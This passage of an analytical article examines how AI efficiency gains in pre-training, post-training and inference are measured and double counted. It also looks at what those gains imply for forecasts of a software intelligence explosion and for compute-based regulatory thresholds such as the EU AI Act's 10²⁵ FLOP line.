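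A test would need four models, one for each combination of old and new pre-training with old and new post-training. If each new method alone gave a threefold gain and both together gave a sixfold gain, the right total would be six, rather than the nine from multiplying the separate gains. Nobody seems to have published such a test on leading models. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that their factors describe small changes, and that progress in one can't substitute for progress in the others over many orders of magnitude.

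Drops in the price of using a model often already include training gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which later cost about $0.04 and scored higher on MMLU. The price fell 500-fold in less than three years. By their figures, the older model had 175 billion parameters and the newer one 8 billion, so each token took about 22 times less arithmetic. Training a much better small model made that reduction possible. Chips, serving methods and profit margins account for the remaining factor of about 23. Multiplying the 500-fold drop by a separate estimate of training progress would count the improvement in small models twice.

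MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid double counting. To estimate how many copies of a model companies could run, they assume that all training progress goes into cheaper inference, and they count it only once. However, they generously assume that ten times as much effective training compute makes inference ten times cheaper. Under the Chinchilla rule, which they work through in a footnote, halving a model's size requires four times the training efficiency, so a tenfold gain in training makes inference only about 3.2 times cheaper.

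### Amodei's fourfold estimate

In a widely quoted 2025 passage, which Byrnes reproduces, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that AI companies regularly discover "compute multipliers", changes that let them reach a given result for less. With a twofold multiplier, for example, a score of 40% on a coding task costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He says most multipliers are around 1.2-fold, some are twofold and a few are tenfold. A 2020 paper from his team put their combined effect at 1.68-fold a year, and he guesses that it is now about fourfold a year.

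Byrnes objects that fourfold a year for seven years compounds to about 16,000-fold. By his estimate, learning methods improved training less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. He suspects that Amodei also counts engineering work that only keeps efficiency where it was. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. That is a real 1.5-fold improvement from the low point, but utilisation is no higher than at the start. Anyone who multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in the number of chips counts part of the growth twice.

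Readers of the post replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that progress may have been slower before. Byrnes accepts this only in part and thinks Amodei's view still implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, but the view is also consistent with a much smaller gain. If the yearly rate was 1.68-fold until 2020 and then rose steadily to fourfold in 2025, the total from 2018 to 2025 would be about 330-fold. That is still more than nanochat's 100-fold gain from everything except hardware, but nanochat is a tiny model, and some methods help more at larger scales.

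Another reply is that compute multipliers include better data. Byrnes doubts that Amodei's wording supports this, since Amodei's examples are changes to the model's design and more efficient ways of running it on hardware. By Byrnes's figures for nanochat, learning methods and optimisation together gave a 12.5-fold gain over seven years, or 1.4-fold a year, and including data raises this to 1.9-fold a year.

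Amodei's wording also leaves it unclear whether the fourfold figure includes better chips. He says the older estimate of 1.68 left out efficiency and hardware, then gives his new one. If the new estimate includes them, dividing it by hardware gains of 1.3- to 1.49-fold leaves about 2.7- to 3.1-fold for everything else, which is close to the usual estimates for pre-training. Multiplying the fourfold figure by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports would then count hardware gains twice, because that growth already reflects cheaper chips. Multiplying it by the 3.5-fold growth in training costs would avoid this and give a 14-fold yearly increase in effective compute instead of 20-fold.

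Byrnes's double-counting explanation is plausible, but he admits that it is a guess about what Amodei had in mind. The fourfold figure is best read as an insider's estimate of several kinds of progress together. It can't serve as a rate of progress for pre-training methods alone, and multiplying it by separate estimates for data or hardware risks counting those gains twice.

### What the overall trends can assign

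Another approach is to measure total progress and try to divide it among the phases. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale using their results on many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Reasoning training doesn't account for all of the other 8 points, or 57% of progress, because reasoning models also write longer answers, and some of those points come from using more compute at inference. Developers have also moved their best people and base models to reasoning systems, which probably slows the non-reasoning trend and makes the gap look larger. Training compute for leading models also kept growing. The index is good evidence that progress was faster with reasoning models, but because it doesn't measure cost,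 it can't show how much of the difference came from better post-training and how much from longer answers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. Tadepalli reports that the horizon of leading models has doubled every four to seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this growth as the result of training compute and algorithms. In their model, spending on compute also produces better algorithms, because research needs compute. Since both the horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

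This changes the meaning of any percentage split. Suppose an analyst credits algorithms with 46% of the growth in time horizon and compute with 54%. If the two were independent, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the horizon's growth by 27%. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it would slow it by 50%, because algorithmic progress would slow as well. In their projection based on OpenAI's expected compute, models that complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrive seven years later than they would on the simple trend. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental support for the theory as limited.

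"Algorithms" in such a split also covers every phase. A longer horizon could come from a better base model, more reinforcement learning or an agent that uses more tokens per task, and the horizon alone doesn't show which. The measured horizon also depends on METR's choice of software tasks and on the statistical curve fitted to the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different models and questions when the measure is useful at all. Any division of the horizon's growth is at least as uncertain as the horizon estimate.

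A company can see its own training runs, so it should be able to do better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers its newest model and examines whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the main figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributes to more investment and computing power.

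AI agents wrote over 75% of the company's production code. The share of proposed code changes that staff handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs failed. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff.

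Six weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, had sped up model development and improved performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the effect grew in the autumn or was too small for the index to detect. The October account deserves more weight because it gives figures, though they come from the company.

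Neither account says where in the pipeline the gains occurred. More computing power could mean a larger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning or more experiments, and AI-written code could improve all of them. To assign Argon's gain to a phase, Google would need to apply its old post-training to the new base model and its new post-training to the old one, then compare all the versions at the same inference budget.

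## Forecasting with gains from different phases

Training gains and inference gains lead to different forecasts because developers can use them for different things. More efficient training gives a developer a better model only after its next training run, while more efficient inference lets it run more copies of a model it already has, often straight away. This difference matters most if the copies do AI research.

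Suppose a developer trains the running example, a model with 100 billion parameters, in 75 days and then runs it on the same chips. If the chips do as many operations per second as they did in training, they generate about 930,000 tokens a second, enough for some 65,000 copies that each write ten words a second. A threefold gain in inference efficiency would let the same chips run about 200,000 copies. Actual numbers would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model.

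### Research that speeds up research

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware. It hasn't happened, but AI does a growing share of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of research and development work its AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

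More AI researchers don't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. An infinite series of such doublings would take eight months in total, though physical limits would end it before then.

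The number r is how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and with r = 3 it takes 37% less time. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI, and calculate that at those values the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation if nothing else slowed it.

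### More researchers and more tasks

Forecasting with a single r assumes that a thousand mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, instead separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of inference compute on tasks it can already do, so it determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do.

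Efficiency can't sustain an explosion alone, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. In the model, even unlimited copies can raise research output to at most

human-only output / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about six times human-only output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. Capability alone fails for a different reason. If the chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, teaching the AI more tasks spreads those 1,000 more thinly and adds none.

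Both therefore have to improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. For efficiency, the test is

growth in inference efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The rates are in natural-log units per year, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth and 0.86 means 2.4-fold. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading companies. A ratio above 1 sustains acceleration because each doubling of research effort then makes AI more than twice as efficient. At 1.07, the gain is about 2.1-fold, just over that threshold.

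The matching ratio for capability, based on METR's time horizon, is 3.45. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could previously do. The 60% estimate relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the ratio to about 1.4, which still passes.

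Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The finding that the efficiency rate matters most is more useful. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

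If the value passed the test only narrowly, progress would accelerate gradually rather than take off suddenly. Under Eth and Davidson's formula, a value of 1.07 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 4% less time than the last, so efficiency would have to double about 15 times before the pace of progress doubled.

### Whether training gains belong in the ratio

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four rates. Half the weight goes to the only inference rate, 1.17, which comes from *The Price of Progress*. The other half is split equally among 0.99 for language-model pre-training, 0.92 for image classifiers and 0.09 for the part of pre-training progress that doesn't depend on scale.

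| Efficiency rate used | Growth per year | Ratio to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Inference rate only | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| All four, as Tadepalli weights them | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Average of the three training rates | 1.9× | 0.78 |

The inference rate passes the test. The average of the three training rates fails, but only because of the 0.09; the other two would pass on their own, at 1.15 and 1.07. The result therefore depends on how much weight the 0.09 gets. Tadepalli acknowledges that training rates measure the wrong thing, but includes them because the inference rate comes from a few open models over a short period. That concern is reasonable, but the training rates aren't noisy estimates of the inference rate. Under the Chinchilla rule, a yearly training rate would translate into an inference rate only about half as large on a logarithmic scale.

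The 0.99 and 0.09 figures also conflict. Both describe language-model pre-training from 2012 to 2023, but the lower one leaves out gains that grow with compute. Rather than average the two, an analyst should use the lower figure if they expect those gains to stop on fixed hardware and the higher figure if they expect them to continue.

Using inference gains alone is cleaner, even though it gives a wide range. The break-even rate is 2.36-fold a year, and the price data support a two- to threefold gain. The resulting ratios run from 0.81 to 1.28, so the true value could be above or below 1.

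The measure of research effort is just as uncertain. Including experiment compute raises its growth to 1.15 and lowers the ratio to 0.80. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, and using that growth rate instead would raise the ratio to 4.4. This alternative may suit the price data better, because many companies contributed to the fall in open-model prices. It lies far outside the range in the simulations, so the simulations probably understate the uncertainty from this input.

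The model leaves out training runs and experiments. The only compute it includes is the inference that AI researchers use, and it assumes every efficiency gain takes effect immediately. But prices for a given score fall partly because developers train better small models, which takes time.

### Waiting for training runs

Tom Davidson considers this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training runs can get shorter as methods improve, so the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model may not be a fixed limit on how fast one generation can follow another. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, as long as the chips can still share the work efficiently.

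Davidson's central assumption is that software must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles, which corresponds to r = 1.25. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the length of training runs, which takes a sixth doubling. Retraining therefore makes acceleration about 20% slower but doesn't stop it. The delay is larger in more explosive scenarios; if one doubling were enough without retraining, the developer would need two with it.

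His spreadsheet model gives a much longer delay. The model starts when AI has just taken over all AI research and software is doubling every month or so, roughly ten times today's pace. The scenario with retraining splits compute equally between research and continuous training, while the one without it uses all the compute for research and assumes improvements take effect immediately. The table shows how many months pass before software improves without limit, which can happen only in the model.

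| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The process takes about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The 20% figure assumes that developers gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so that runs are already short when AI takes over the research. The spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over before developers have shortened their runs. Forethought presents both estimates as rough.

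Frontier runs have been getting longer, so the 100-day column is the safer assumption for now. If methods improved ten times faster, developers would have good reason to shorten their runs. They could also rely on gains that need no new base model, but savings from serving software alone would soon run out. The 13-fold limit given earlier for faster memory transfers is fewer than four doublings, which is not enough to double the pace even once in Davidson's central case. To avoid retraining for longer, developers would have to rely mostly on post-training.

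### What fixed hardware might prevent

Researchers need compute to test ideas, and adding AI researchers without adding chips doesn't increase the compute available. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) represents this constraint with a standard economic formula, in which a parameter ρ measures how well research labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and labour and compute have equal weight, fixed compute limits progress to 2^(−1/ρ) times today's pace, however many researchers there are. The limit is about six times today's pace if ρ is −0.4, an estimate for US manufacturing, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2.

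Forethought expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, because better algorithms also let experiments use less compute and because the economic estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10–40%. Whether such gains are possible depends mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. Tadepalli cites a study in which labour can readily replace compute if all research compute counts, but not at all if only experiments near the scale of the largest models count. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they must.

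Gains that depend on scale are a more direct problem. Past estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing fast, and some inventions, especially the Transformer, became more valuable as compute grew. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that if progress were half as fast with fixed training compute, r would also halve, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Halving the range of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, which is all below the threshold. A halving also roughly matches the earlier calculation for pre-training with fixed compute. Inference gains might slow too, since small models improve partly by learning from ever-larger ones.

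Better data may also become harder to produce once AI surpasses the experts who now supply it. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, and would be surprised if data problems made it take more than twice as long. That estimate is less convincing if most past progress in pre-training came from better data, as it did in Patel and Han's small-scale tests.

A third difficulty applies particularly to inference gains, because they add researchers who work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, since some steps have to wait for others. Training runs have such steps, and a million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating each other's work. If tools for dividing up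 research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual forecast of an explosion in progress still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve slowly enough, progress speeds up once and then continues at a steady rate.

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. This would test the effect of a sudden, very large increase in research staff, which the historical data can't show because no company has ever increased its research staff a thousandfold in a year.

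### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a now-revoked US executive order. Regulators like this measure because developers can estimate it before a model exists, though *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using it alone.

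Gains from every phase weaken a fixed threshold:

- If pre-training becomes two to three times as efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁴ after two to three years.
- Post-training counts towards the total but can add far more capability than compute. A model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 20% more for reasoning training stays below the EU line at 9.6 × 10²⁴. On suitable benchmarks, it could match a model with ten times as much pre-training.
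- Inference after release doesn't count at all. On the exchange rate in MIRI's data, the running example, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could match a model above the EU line on some science questions by writing roughly 14 to 25 times as many tokens.

Small differences in accounting can also matter. By the 6ND rule, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting post-training compute could put it over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

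Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The exchange rate would imply roughly this if it held over such a wide range. But the plateaus in MIRI's data are evidence against it holding that far, and models with more training compute score higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla, who did the analysis, concludes that thresholds remain useful but need regular adjustment. He looked only at single attempts, so the result doesn't cover repeated sampling with a reliable checker.

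Ord worries more about a loop in which a developer uses long reasoning to produce good answers, trains a model to give them without the reasoning, and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Ord notes that the compute for such a loop counts as training under the EU Act, but he reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a model goes on the market. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal work that finds the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, although how to apply it to inference remains unclear.

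MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes much lower limits as part of a plan to halt the development of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to the post-training of existing models. The team reasons that governments can't recall models whose weights are already public but can prevent large modifications to them.

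The treaty would limit post-training separately because it can improve an old model, but the limit would still allow a lot of post-training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used an estimated 2–7 × 10²² FLOP, and distilling R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model used less than a hundredth of the limit. Both would be legal unless the treaty's administrators lowered the limit.

Ord, whose report GovAI published, would keep the existing thresholds and add to them. One option is a second threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. Another is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget and regulate it based on the results. The EU could do this under its current law, because the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's code of practice already asks developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute.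 Ord also suggests that companies disclose the abilities of unreleased models.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would account for the trade-off between the two, but the weights vary by task, and users can change how much inference compute they use after a regulator has classified the model.

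AI companies hold the most relevant information for forecasting an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, and how companies divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Tadepalli suggests that governments could cap efficiency progress to prevent an explosion. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency ratio by about 6% would be enough, but the uncertainty in that estimate is far larger than 6%. Such a cap therefore couldn't work without the better data that the reports would provide.

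### Reading a claimed yearly rate

1. Which cost fell? A rate for training doesn't show how much cheaper answers have become or how many AI researchers a company can run.
2. Does the rate hold capability fixed or the budget? The first measures catch-up progress, and the second measures frontier progress.
3. Did the old and new systems use the same compute per answer? If not, part of the gain is extra spending.
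4. Does the rate include better chips, lower profit margins or bigger budgets? If so, a forecast shouldn't add them again.
5. Was training compute growing at the time? A forecast for fixed hardware needs a rate that excludes gains from scale.
6. What must a developer do to get the gain? A serving update may take days, but a new base model takes months.
7. How many models, tasks and years does the estimate cover? If the range runs from twofold to tenfold, a forecast should use the whole range.
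8. What are the units? A rate of 0.92 in natural-log units, growth of 2.5-fold a year and a doubling time of nine months are all the same.
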